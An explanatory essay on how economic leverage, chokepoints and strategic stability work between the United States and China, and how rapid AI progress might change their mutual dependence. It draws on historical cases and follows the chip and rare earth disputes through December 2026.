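# How rapid AI development could change leverage and vulnerability between the United States and China

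## What do leverage, vulnerability and stability mean between rival states?

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and lead in artificial intelligence (AI). They are rivals, but each supplies things the other cannot easily do without. Companies in the United States and allied countries design and make the most advanced computer chips. Chinese companies refine most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electric motors and guided weapons. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Beijing tightened its controls on rare earth exports in 2025.

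Some analysts argue that rapid progress in AI would upset this balance, because a new technology gives countries new things to withhold from each other and may let them do without some of the old ones. Judging that argument requires understanding how trade gives one country power over another, and what makes a relationship between armed rivals stable or dangerous. Economists and political scientists developed most of the vocabulary before modern AI, to study embargoes and nuclear weapons.

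### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic account of leverage through trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade is dangerous because both partners benefit from it and so have something to lose. Any government that controls its borders can cut off trade. Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade strengthens a state. Under the supply effect, imports provide goods that the state needs for its industry or army. Under the influence effect, trade makes the partner dependent, so the state can pressure it by threatening to stop trading.

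The influence effect grows with the partner's gain from the trade, the time and hardship involved in finding other buyers and suppliers, and the strength of the groups inside the partner country that live off the trade. If trade between a large and a small country makes up half of the small country's foreign trade but one percent of the large one's, stopping it would cause a crisis in the small country and only a minor disruption in the large one. A government that wants influence therefore has a reason to seek small partners and even to overpay them, as Germany did in south-eastern Europe in the 1930s.

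The book found few readers at first. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen noted in March 2026 that it drew a single brief summary in the *American Political Science Review*. Economists have since tested its predictions with modern trade data. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper in which David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton measured how much pressure countries can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. That result covers each country's trading partners in general. The pressure the two could put on each other depends a good deal on particular goods, which trade totals can hide.

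### The loss that remains after adjustment

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, divides dependence into sensitivity, the loss a country suffers as soon as a supply stops, and vulnerability, the loss it would still suffer after changing its policies and looking for substitutes. A country can be very sensitive to a cutoff but hardly vulnerable to it.

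Fishman (2026) gives the example of medical masks in *How to Fight an Economic War*. In January 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and American producers met less than a tenth of demand. When COVID-19 spread, Beijing kept masks for its own population and American shops ran out. But masks are simple to make and need little capital, so within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks and the dependence was largely gone.

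Rare earths are a much harder case than masks, mostly because they take longer to replace. A typical mining project takes nine years to reach production, and even US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's optimistic estimate for breaking China's hold on the supply chain was two years. When a country loses an input, its total loss is roughly the yearly cost of the shortage multiplied by the replacement time, plus any lasting cost if the substitute is more expensive or worse. A stockpile covers the shortage for a while but doesn't lower the price of the substitute.

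Vulnerability also depends on the time period considered. A large country can open mines and build refineries over twenty years, but probably not during a trade dispute or war, which is when its government has to decide whether to give way.

### From vulnerability to leverage

Leverage is the ability to change a rival's behaviour by threatening harm, after allowing for the harm to oneself. Many threats against a vulnerable rival give a government less leverage than they seem to, because carrying them out would also hurt its own country. Canada is highly vulnerable to American tariffs because it sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere. But Fishman cites an estimate by the economist David Henderson that a 25 percent tariff on Canada would cost Americans about $700 per household, and American refineries and power grids depend on Canadian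 supply. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate on Canada was 3.1 percent, the lowest among major American trading partners.

The strongest leverage comes from a chokepoint, a stage in a supply chain or network that few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly bypass. Fishman looks for cases where one country or a group of close allies has a near monopoly, no short-term substitutes exist, and using the chokepoint would hurt the target far more than those who control it. By his figures, the dollar is used in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. The American consumer market is enormous but takes only about 13 percent of the world's imports, so an exporter that loses it can still sell to most of the world.

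Governments also withhold goods simply to make a rival weaker, whatever the rival then does. This aim conflicts with preserving leverage. Fishman illustrates the conflict with a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. If Washington wants to deter an invasion by threatening economic punishment, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and save the option of cutting off access. If it wants to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut off access now. It could still offer to lift the restrictions later, but it would have less left to threaten.

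Using leverage also weakens it, both over the target and over other states. After the United States sanctioned Russia in 2014, China concluded that it could be next and launched its own payment system in 2015. About 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now participate. The system does not rival the dollar, and Fishman thinks China wants it mainly as insurance.

### Networks as weapons

The early work on interdependence dealt mostly with pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, moved the argument to networks, which consist of points, such as banks or computers, and the links between them. In many networks, newcomers tend to link to points that already have many links, because that is where everyone else is, and eventually most of the traffic runs through a few hubs. Firms create this pattern to lower their costs, not for political ends. Once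 a hub exists, a competitor has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move at the same time. Farrell and Newman argue that such imbalances last, whereas Keohane and Nye expected them to shrink as new hubs appeared.

One of their two detailed cases is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It carried its first message in 1977, when roughly 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

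A state with power over such a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. A state can also deny others the use of the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. In 2012, under European Union rules and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it far harder for Iran to receive payment for its exports. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) describes the benefit as a bargaining advantage, which is much the same as leverage.

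A government can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has legal authority over the hub and institutions that can give the order. Farrell and Newman give the internet as an example. So much traffic passes through American companies and exchange points that American agencies can collect information there without help from allies, but the government has no domestic institutions through which it could demand that other countries be excluded.

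Farrell and Newman's theory does not cover ordinary commodities that have many sellers and need no shared network. Refined rare earths, however, have so few sellers that one government can still cut off supply, though that government learns less from a shipment of metal than from a bank's messages. In 2019 Farrell and Newman counted the United States, the European Union and "increasingly" China as the powers able to benefit from weaponized interdependence. By August 2025 they were warning, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, that Washington had to defend its interests against other powers with chokepoints of their own.

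### Strategic stability

When two rivals can both do serious harm, the danger may restrain them or tempt one of them to act first. Nuclear strategists have thought longest about this problem, and recent proposals for keeping competition over AI stable borrow from them. In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to define strategic stability as a situation in which no country has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), but people have never used the term consistently. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in arms-control talks with Russia, heard it used in three broad ways (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The narrowest covers incentives to use nuclear weapons first and to build more of them. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still takes this meaning as the baseline, while noting that governments read the term differently.

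Karpavičiūtė (2019), in *Strategic Stability*, divides the subject into three parts:

- First-strike stability: neither side would gain by attacking first, even with complete surprise.
- Crisis stability: in a confrontation, neither side feels pressure to escalate before the other does.
- Arms race stability: neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons in order to get ahead or to avoid falling behind.

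Many writers count only two kinds of stability because they treat crisis stability and first-strike stability as the same thing, as the analyst Joshua Pollack did in a talk to American physicists in 2017. There is a case for separating them, because a government may see nothing to gain by attacking and still believe, at a tense moment, that its rival is about to attack. The rival may think the same. Fear and haste can then lead to a war that neither side expected to gain from.

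During the Cold War, secure retaliation produced first-strike stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side launches a surprise attack that destroys 90 percent of the other's. The hundred surviving warheads are enough to devastate the attacker's largest cities, so the attacker would lose more than it could hope to win. Both sides' safety therefore depended on how many warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets. Both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines, which the other side could not reliably find.

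Missile defence threatened this arrangement, since a country able to shoot down its rival's last hundred warheads might be tempted to strike first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences as well as offensive missiles. *Strategic stability and its limits*, an essay on the economist Thomas Schelling, traces the thinking behind those agreements to his idea of stability through mutual vulnerability. It also casts doubt on this simple account, because Schelling favoured nuclear coercion as well as stability, and the United States pursued both.

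Secure retaliation did much less to calm crises or slow the arms race. The Carnegie Moscow Center describes a pervasive fear of a first strike throughout the Cold War, and several occasions, even after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one side wrongly believed it was under missile attack. Arbatov (2019) concludes in *Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence supports security only when combined with negotiated limits, and that without them it feeds an endless arms race.

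The threat of economic retaliation also fades faster than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A submarine's missiles remain a threat for years, but the target of an embargo starts looking for substitutes as soon as the embargo begins, and often earlier. A government that expects to lose its leverage therefore has some reason to use it early.

### AGI, superintelligence and the pace of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it. Researchers and companies dispute both definitions. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which measures usefulness more than cognition.

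Even one person's use of the term "AGI" can shift. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell compares two 2025 articles by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with great influence on American AI policy. In the earlier article, AGI meant systems at the level of the world's top scientists, which would likely arrive by the end of the decade. A few months later, Schmidt and his co-author Selina Xu called the timing uncertain and wrote that science had found no clear path to intelligence that surpasses humans. Schmidt had partly changed his mind about timing, but he may also have been setting a higher bar for what counts as AGI.

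The timing matters to Farrell because, in his account, American chip controls rested on a bet that AGI was near, that whoever reached it first would probably win, and that control of chips could hold China back. He doubted that AGI was close. Measurements from 2026 show very fast progress, though none of them settles when AGI will arrive:

- METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that AI systems complete half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent in March, and in May it warned that its tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours.
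- The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, in March 2026. The best AI system then scored about 0.5 percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) the foundation reported 62.7 percent under its standard conditions, and said that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.
- Anthropic, another American AI company, reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, against less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

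All of this work is done on computers, and mines and refineries do not speed up at the same rate. A task length that doubles every 89 days would double about eight times in the two years that Bessent allowed for breaking China's hold on rare earths. No one knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR's current tasks are too short to track it much further.

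## Why would a new technology change which country depends on the other?

Faster progress in AI does not by itself change what the United States and China can withhold from each other. The claim that it would rests on a more general argument about how countries come to depend on new technologies:

1. A new technology needs inputs that the older one did not.
2. At first, few places can supply those inputs.
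3. Users reorganise their work around the technology, and after a while they cannot easily go back.
4. The suppliers therefore gain leverage over the users.
5. When suppliers use that leverage, users look harder for replacements, and the leverage shrinks.
6. A general technology such as AGI would do all this in many fields at once.

Several authors defend parts of this argument. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, explain how adopting a technology can make a country vulnerable to those who supply it, with oil as their main example and computer chips as a modern one. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, argues that economic dependence on a concentrated input becomes geopolitical leverage when the input lies in another country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI may transform the foundations of both economic and military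 power, because it could automate labour and help one military dominate its rivals. This last claim is a forecast, while the earlier ones describe things that have happened before and can be tested against history.

### How dependence builds up

Ding and Dafoe, both then at the University of Oxford, judge whether a government should treat a good as strategic by multiplying three factors: how much the good matters to the economy or the armed forces, how far firms and individual military services will neglect its wider costs or benefits, and how far those costs or benefits fall on one country and not on its rivals. A good that scores zero on any factor is not strategic. Machine guns, for instance, are essential to an infantry platoon but are not strategic, because most countries can easily make or buy them.

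Dependence can grow without anyone deciding that it should, because a company that buys a cheap part from the only foreign supplier keeps the saving while the whole country bears the risk of a cut-off. The same thing can happen with a domestic supplier. In November 1988, Avtex, an American apparel company, announced that it was closing. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets. Engineers could have certified another source or adapted another fibre, but the remaining rayon would have run out first, so officials and aerospace companies negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open.

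New inputs do not always come from few places, though. Uranium became far more important with nuclear weapons, and some countries may have been vulnerable for a time, but the ore turned out to be plentiful and widespread. Governments also misjudge which products have few suppliers. In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many machine tools were standard products with several sources, and new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were starting to reduce American reliance on Japan, but the import limits held them back. Japan dominated American imports of some narrower products, such as machines for grinding ceramics, and Ding and Dafoe think the government should have focused on those.

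Dependence also varies with whether a country must keep buying an input or needs to acquire a technology only once. An oil embargo hurts more each month, but no supplier can take nuclear weapons back from a country that has learned to build them. AI involves both kinds of dependence. Users keep an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once they have downloaded it, but they can lose access to a company's cloud service in a day. Chips fall in between, because a supplier that stops selling them cannot switch off the ones already installed. But Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI processors lose value quickly as more efficient generations appear. Marciniak adds that cheaper and open-weight models increase competition without removing the dependence on advanced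 chips and large cloud providers.

Cutting off a country's supply of a material can also push it to make a substitute. Before the First World War, Chile mined almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. When a British naval blockade stopped the shipments, German industry made synthetic nitrogen instead. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might otherwise have lost the war much earlier.

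### The Royal Navy's change from coal to oil

In the years before 1914, Britain's navy switched from coal, which Britain had in abundance, to oil, which it had to import. *Naval Innovation* (Dahl, 2001) describes the strong position coal had given Britain. Navies around the world preferred Welsh coal, and Britain had a global network of coaling stations. As late as 1904, the minister in charge of the navy said a switch to oil was impossible because the world did not have enough of it.

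One of his successors, Winston Churchill, defended the switch on technical grounds in the House of Commons on 17 July 1913 (Hansard, 1913). An oil-burning ship could travel at least 40 percent farther than a coal-burning one on the same weight of fuel. A few men could refuel it, at sea if necessary, whereas loading coal exhausted the whole crew and left the ship unfit to fight for a time. The navy also wanted a division of battleships fast enough to outmanoeuvre the German fleet. The naval war college had put the necessary speed at 25 knots, at least four more than battleships could then reach, and Churchill concluded that only oil could provide it. Burning coal would also have made new light cruisers three or four knots slower.

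Users then reorganised around the new fuel, which largely fits the argument. By the time of the speech, Britain had built or was building more than 100 destroyers that could burn only oil, along with five fast battleships. But the five ordinary-speed battleships in the 1913–14 programme ran mainly on coal, which Churchill called convenient given the price of oil.

That price had almost doubled in under two years, and the cost of shipping oil had risen by 60 or 70 percent. The world was not short of oil, and the navy had burned less than 200,000 tons the previous year, about 0.4 percent of a world output of nearly 50 million. Churchill blamed most of the increase on growing demand, and some of the rest on a few wealthy companies that were trying to control the market. He was sure that Britain could get the oil but feared that it would have to overpay. So companies were the first to have leverage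 over the Royal Navy, and it took the form of a higher price. Governments saw that oil could give them leverage too. *A Farewell to King Coal* (2018), a history of the transition from 1898 to 1917, cites an American naval memorandum on using oil exports to limit how far possible enemies adopted oil engines. The United States was the only other country that had moved far towards an oil-fired navy by 1914, and it had plenty of oil, so the new technology did not make it depend on imports as Britain did.

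The Admiralty, which ran the navy, began to secure its oil supply before anyone had cut it off. It built up a reserve, prepared contracts of about five years with suppliers in different parts of the world, and favoured sea routes that the navy could protect. Churchill also wanted the Admiralty to refine oil and to own or control some of it at the source. The government later bought 51 percent of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company and negotiated a secret 20-year supply contract. *A Farewell to King Coal* finds that government efforts of this kind brought vast new supplies to market and lowered prices, which helped oil replace coal across the world's energy system. The search for security therefore left everyone more reliant on oil, even as it reduced the danger posed by any single supplier.

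Britain still ran short of oil in 1917 because enemy attacks on tankers reduced its supply. Its warships had to stay in harbour as much as possible, and the navy limited destroyers to 20 knots. No supplier had refused to sell, so counting suppliers would not have revealed that the shipping route was the weak point.

The advantage Britain gained by taking this risk did not last. Germany did not build surface warships that ran on oil alone until after the First World War, so the Royal Navy had the speed it wanted during the war. Dahl finds no sign that this speed decided the conflict. By the Second World War every navy had switched to oil and the gains cancelled out, but Britain still had to import its oil. Fear of falling behind had also hurried the decision, and some of that fear was mistaken. Admiral Fisher, the leading advocate of oil, regularly received incorrect reports of German progress.

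Britain's experience was probably not typical, because Britain was rich, had the strongest navy in the world, and had several years to prepare. Churchill also argued that oil added little to the danger the country already faced, because an enemy that could stop the few ships carrying the navy's oil could also stop Britain's imports of grain and cotton. The argument about new technologies is applied to one new input at a time, so it can exaggerate the change if a country is already exposed through other goods or the same sea lanes.

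### Japan and American oil in 1941

Japan had none of these protections. In 1941 the United States produced more than 60 percent of the world's petroleum and supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. Oil is hard to stockpile because countries burn so much of it, and Japan was already fighting a war in China.

Japan had plenty of warning that it could lose its American fuel. The United States ended the two countries' commercial treaty in January 1940, and Japan was trying to become self-sufficient in case of an embargo. But it needed fuel in the meantime, so it kept buying American gasoline, according to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*. On 25 July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets. JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, describes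 an outright ban on oil exports after that, while Penn State's notes describe a freeze that became an embargo because Japan could no longer pay. The shipments had stopped by 1 August, and in September Japan's war minister was telling students to save fuel.

Few countries have been as vulnerable as Japan was that summer, and American leverage still failed. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to put off a war with Japan for as long as possible, because his forces were too weak to fight in two oceans. Japanese leaders decided to replace the lost oil by force. The nearest large source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December was meant to keep the American fleet from interfering. As the argument holds, an embargo makes its target look for replacements, but the target may try to take them from another country by force. A government whose stockpile is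 shrinking also has to decide whether to go to war while it still has enough fuel to fight.

The case is less useful for understanding how new technologies create dependence, because oil was a familiar fuel by 1941 and Japan had relied on imports of it for years. The embargo was also not the only cause of the war. Tokyo had been preparing to expand into south-east Asia since the mid-1930s. The dependence was mostly one-way, as Japan had nothing to withhold that could have hurt the United States as badly. In 2025, by contrast, Beijing responded to American pressure with export controls on rare earths.

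### What a cut-off costs when AI changes both sides of the sum

Britain became more dependent but also better able to cope with that dependence. The following example uses invented figures to show how AI could affect both at once.

Suppose losing an input costs a country $10 billion a month when it has no replacement. New supply grows steadily from zero until it fully replaces the input after 24 months, and a stockpile covers the first six. When the stockpile runs out, new supply already meets a quarter of the need, so the loss starts at $7.5 billion a month. It falls steadily to zero over the remaining 18 months. The total loss is half of 18 times $7.5 billion, or $67.5 billion.

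Suppose that AI halves the replacement time, perhaps by helping engineers design a substitute. New supply meets half the need by the time the stockpile runs out, and the country loses $15 billion in total. But if the country has also reorganised its economy around AI, and AI requires the missing input, each month without it may do three times the damage, raising the total loss to $45 billion.

| Case | Monthly cost with no replacement | Replacement time | Monthly loss when the stockpile runs out | Total loss |
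|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | 24 months | $7.5 billion | $67.5 billion |
| AI halves the replacement time | $10 billion | 12 months | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| AI also triples the monthly cost | $30 billion | 12 months | $15 billion | $45 billion |

Faster replacement makes the country less vulnerable, while heavier reliance makes it more vulnerable. With these numbers, faster replacement has the larger effect, and would until the monthly cost reached 4.5 times its original level. Much of that margin comes from the stockpile, which covers a quarter of the original replacement time but half of the shorter one. Without a stockpile, the total would fall only from $120 billion to $60 billion, and doubling the monthly cost would cancel the gain. A reserve therefore becomes more useful as replacement gets faster, provided that the country keeps it full.

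The timing of the losses also changes, which the total doesn't show. In the last case the country loses a third less overall than at the start, but its losses begin at twice the monthly rate and end a year earlier. A rival that wanted concessions could threaten greater immediate harm but would have less time to use the threat. If governments respond more to losses in the first weeks than to the total loss, the rival might gain leverage even though the country had become less vulnerable.

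The two forces may not take effect at the same time. A country could come to rely on AI within a few years while its replacement time stayed at 24 months, because mines and factories take long to build. Its loss would then be $202.5 billion. The example leaves out what the supplier loses by refusing to sell.

### Ding's case for slow diffusion

The example assumes that a country can quickly come to rely on AI throughout its economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that such changes usually take decades. He thinks power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, most widely through its economy, rather than to the country that first dominates an important new industry, as is commonly believed. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading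 machine-based manufacturing across many industries, and it became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan came to dominate consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, but it did not overtake the United States, which adopted computers more broadly. In Ding's account, a large supply of ordinary engineers matters more than a few brilliant laboratories.

If Ding is right, the argument about new dependencies is wrong about timing. A cut-off does little damage while only a few companies use a technology for important work, so suppliers have little leverage in the early years. Those years also give other countries time to develop their own sources. By the time most of the economy relies on the technology, the initial shortage of suppliers may be over.

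*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, but argues that a country would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, before gaining any wealth or influence. That might not always work. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, observes that new technologies rarely replace older ones in international security, and that information technology has military effects only once someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. On this view, AGI would add to the things that countries depend on, and oil, shipping lanes and nuclear weapons would still matter as they do now.

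Even if AI spreads slowly, the dependence remains. Under Ding's theory, the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy would gain the most power, but it would also have the most to lose from a cut-off. Britain faced this trade-off when it chose faster ships that ran on imported fuel, a decision Ding and Dafoe use as their example of how seeking one strategic benefit can create another strategic risk.

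AI may spread faster than machine tools did, because a company can reach an advanced model over the internet, while a factory had to buy the tools, install them and train people to use them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that almost every country other than the United States and China gets its most advanced AI this way. Those two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such systems and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built. Users with remote access don't have to build anything, but the supplier can stop the service at once. Companies still have to change how they work before AI does much for them, and this was the slow part in Ding's historical cases. AGI might do some of that work itself, but nobody knows yet whether it can.

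These figures show other countries becoming dependent on the United States and China. They are much weaker evidence of how much those two depend on each other, since each has its own models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes how middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope to reduce their dependence by building strengths in chips, energy or talent. These powers also hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it, a view close to Ding's.

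The claim that AGI would affect many fields at once is harder to assess. Oil also spread to many fields, as ships, cars, aircraft and factories came to need it, but that took decades. AI could make many industries depend on the same chips, data centres and power supplies, so one cut-off would hit them all at once. A country could not then rely on its healthy industries to support the damaged ones. *Artificial Intelligence* mentions recent work that models how a dominant state can extract concessions by coordinating threats across several economic relationships. A state that controlled an input shared by many industries would need to make only one threat.

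Some American officials seem to have expected AGI to end the problem instead. Farrell suspects the chip controls depended mainly on the idea of a self-improving system. If the United States built one first, and it could also speed up science and engineering in many fields, losing leverage over China would hardly matter. But the system would have to produce working substitutes faster than Americans came to rely on it. It would also run on chips and electricity, so it would have to replace its own inputs too.

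## What did the disputes over chips and rare earths show about leverage?

Between 2022 and 2026, the United States and China put much of this theory into practice. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing restricted exports of metals that American industry needs, including rare earths. China won more concessions. Its rare earth controls helped win tariff cuts and the suspension of an American export rule. American chip controls may well have held back Chinese AI companies, but they brought no comparable change in Beijing's policy.

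### Chips and metals, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* calls this the biggest change in decades in American policy on technology exports to China. The rules covered chips above certain performance thresholds, so Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made products that fell just below them. A year later Washington tightened the rules to cover those too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a further rule requiring licences worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May, days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it. Chinese companies could therefore go on renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore. The controls never cut China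 off completely, so their results provide little evidence of what a complete cut-off would do.

The chip controls were also not much of a test of leverage. Ryan Hass, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, describes them as unconditional, meaning that Beijing could not get them lifted by changing its policy on Taiwan or anything else. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted to "maintain as large a lead as possible" over China in foundational technologies. The controls were meant to weaken a rival, so the lack of concessions does not by itself make them a failure.

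Between August 2023 and September 2024, China responded by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors, fibre-optic cables, ammunition and flame retardants. Gallium prices jumped and buyers hurried to find other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip restrictions, China banned sales of all three metals and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite.

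Washington did not loosen its chip controls in response to China's ban on mineral exports to the United States, and it issued the worldwide licensing rule a month later. The ban applied only to the United States, so traders in other countries could resell the metal. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. This was possible even for gallium, which looks like an ideal chokepoint because China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity supply in 2025, compared with only 36 percent of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

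### Rare earths and the Busan truce

The next round began in April 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners and China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements. Within days the two countries had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. In May they agreed in Geneva to roll back most of those increases.

By June, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was saying publicly that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and put the United States in a "crunch". Farrell and his co-author Abraham Newman concluded that Washington was withdrawing its own threats to persuade rivals not to cripple vital parts of the American economy. Rare earths were probably not the only reason for the retreat, because tariffs at that level were also very expensive for American importers. Bloomberg reported more cautiously, in a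 Straits Times article on the minerals ban, that China's export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down".

Tensions rose again in September 2025, when Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China broadened its rare earth controls and extended them to lithium battery materials, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to reduce tariffs and pause other trade measures for a year. The United States suspended the blacklist extension, and China suspended the October controls. The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025) reports that China also suspended the December 2024 minerals ban.

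This was the clearest case in the whole dispute of one government using an export control to get another removed. Several things help explain why rare earths achieved what gallium had not:

- Rare earth magnets go into cars, electric motors and weapons, so a shortage threatens large employers as well as the armed forces.
- The April controls required a licence for every destination, which made it harder to buy through a third country.
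- Replacement takes years, whereas a government facing factory stoppages has weeks.
- China threatened the supply while American companies were already paying for the tariffs.

Beijing's leverage had limits, however. The United States kept its main chip controls after Busan, and Trump said he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of chips at the time. China also gave up less than the word "suspension" suggests, because exporters of gallium, germanium and antimony still needed a licence for each sale, and the April rules on seven rare earths stayed in place. Licensing lets a government apply pressure without breaking a truce, because officials can slow approvals without announcing it. American officials were still complaining of delays in rare earth shipments in September 2026, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*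 (2026).

### Where the truce stood in early December 2026

The Busan truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September that the two governments had extended it to 10 January 2027, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. Washington had considered an extension of three to six months, and Beijing had wanted a longer period of stability.

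The minerals ban ran on a separate timetable. China had suspended it until 27 November 2026, but on 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the extension covers only the second clause of the 2024 notice. The first clause, which bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users, has remained in force throughout.

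Beijing extended the suspension even though Washington had tightened its chip controls on 16 November. The new rules restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips and required licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rules violated understandings between the two presidents. The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US*, published just before the deadline, pointed out that China could retaliate simply by letting the suspension expire.

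The table shows the main measures on each side. The details of China's tariffs, port fees and company sanctions come from *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), an article on a German investor site that relies on other outlets, so they are less certain than the rest.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
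| China's rare earth controls of October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | On hold until 10 January 2027; a 10 percent tariff remains |
| China's special port fees, and its sanctions on some American companies | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
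| American licensing of advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries | New in November 2026 |
| China's licensing of certain legged robots | Starts on 29 December 2026 |

Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* notes that the November summit in Shenzhen produced no further extension of the truce. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington has proposed a 20 percent tariff on a large share of Chinese exports, which could rise to 40 percent if talks fail. Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026) reports that the tariff could take effect in February or March 2027. The proposal gives Washington a new threat to use after the truce expires, and China may make concessions to avoid the tariff.

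The robot controls look much weaker than the rare earth ones. Chinese companies made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a higher share than China has of rare earth refining. But the buyers are mainly researchers and other robot makers, few factories depend on the machines, and Washington had already restricted some foreign-made robots in July. Shares in Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, fell by as much as 9.2 percent after China announced the controls. A near monopoly gives little leverage when customers can wait and the supplier's own companies need the sales. China officially presents the controls as a security measure, and Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry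 promising to approve applications that meet its requirements.

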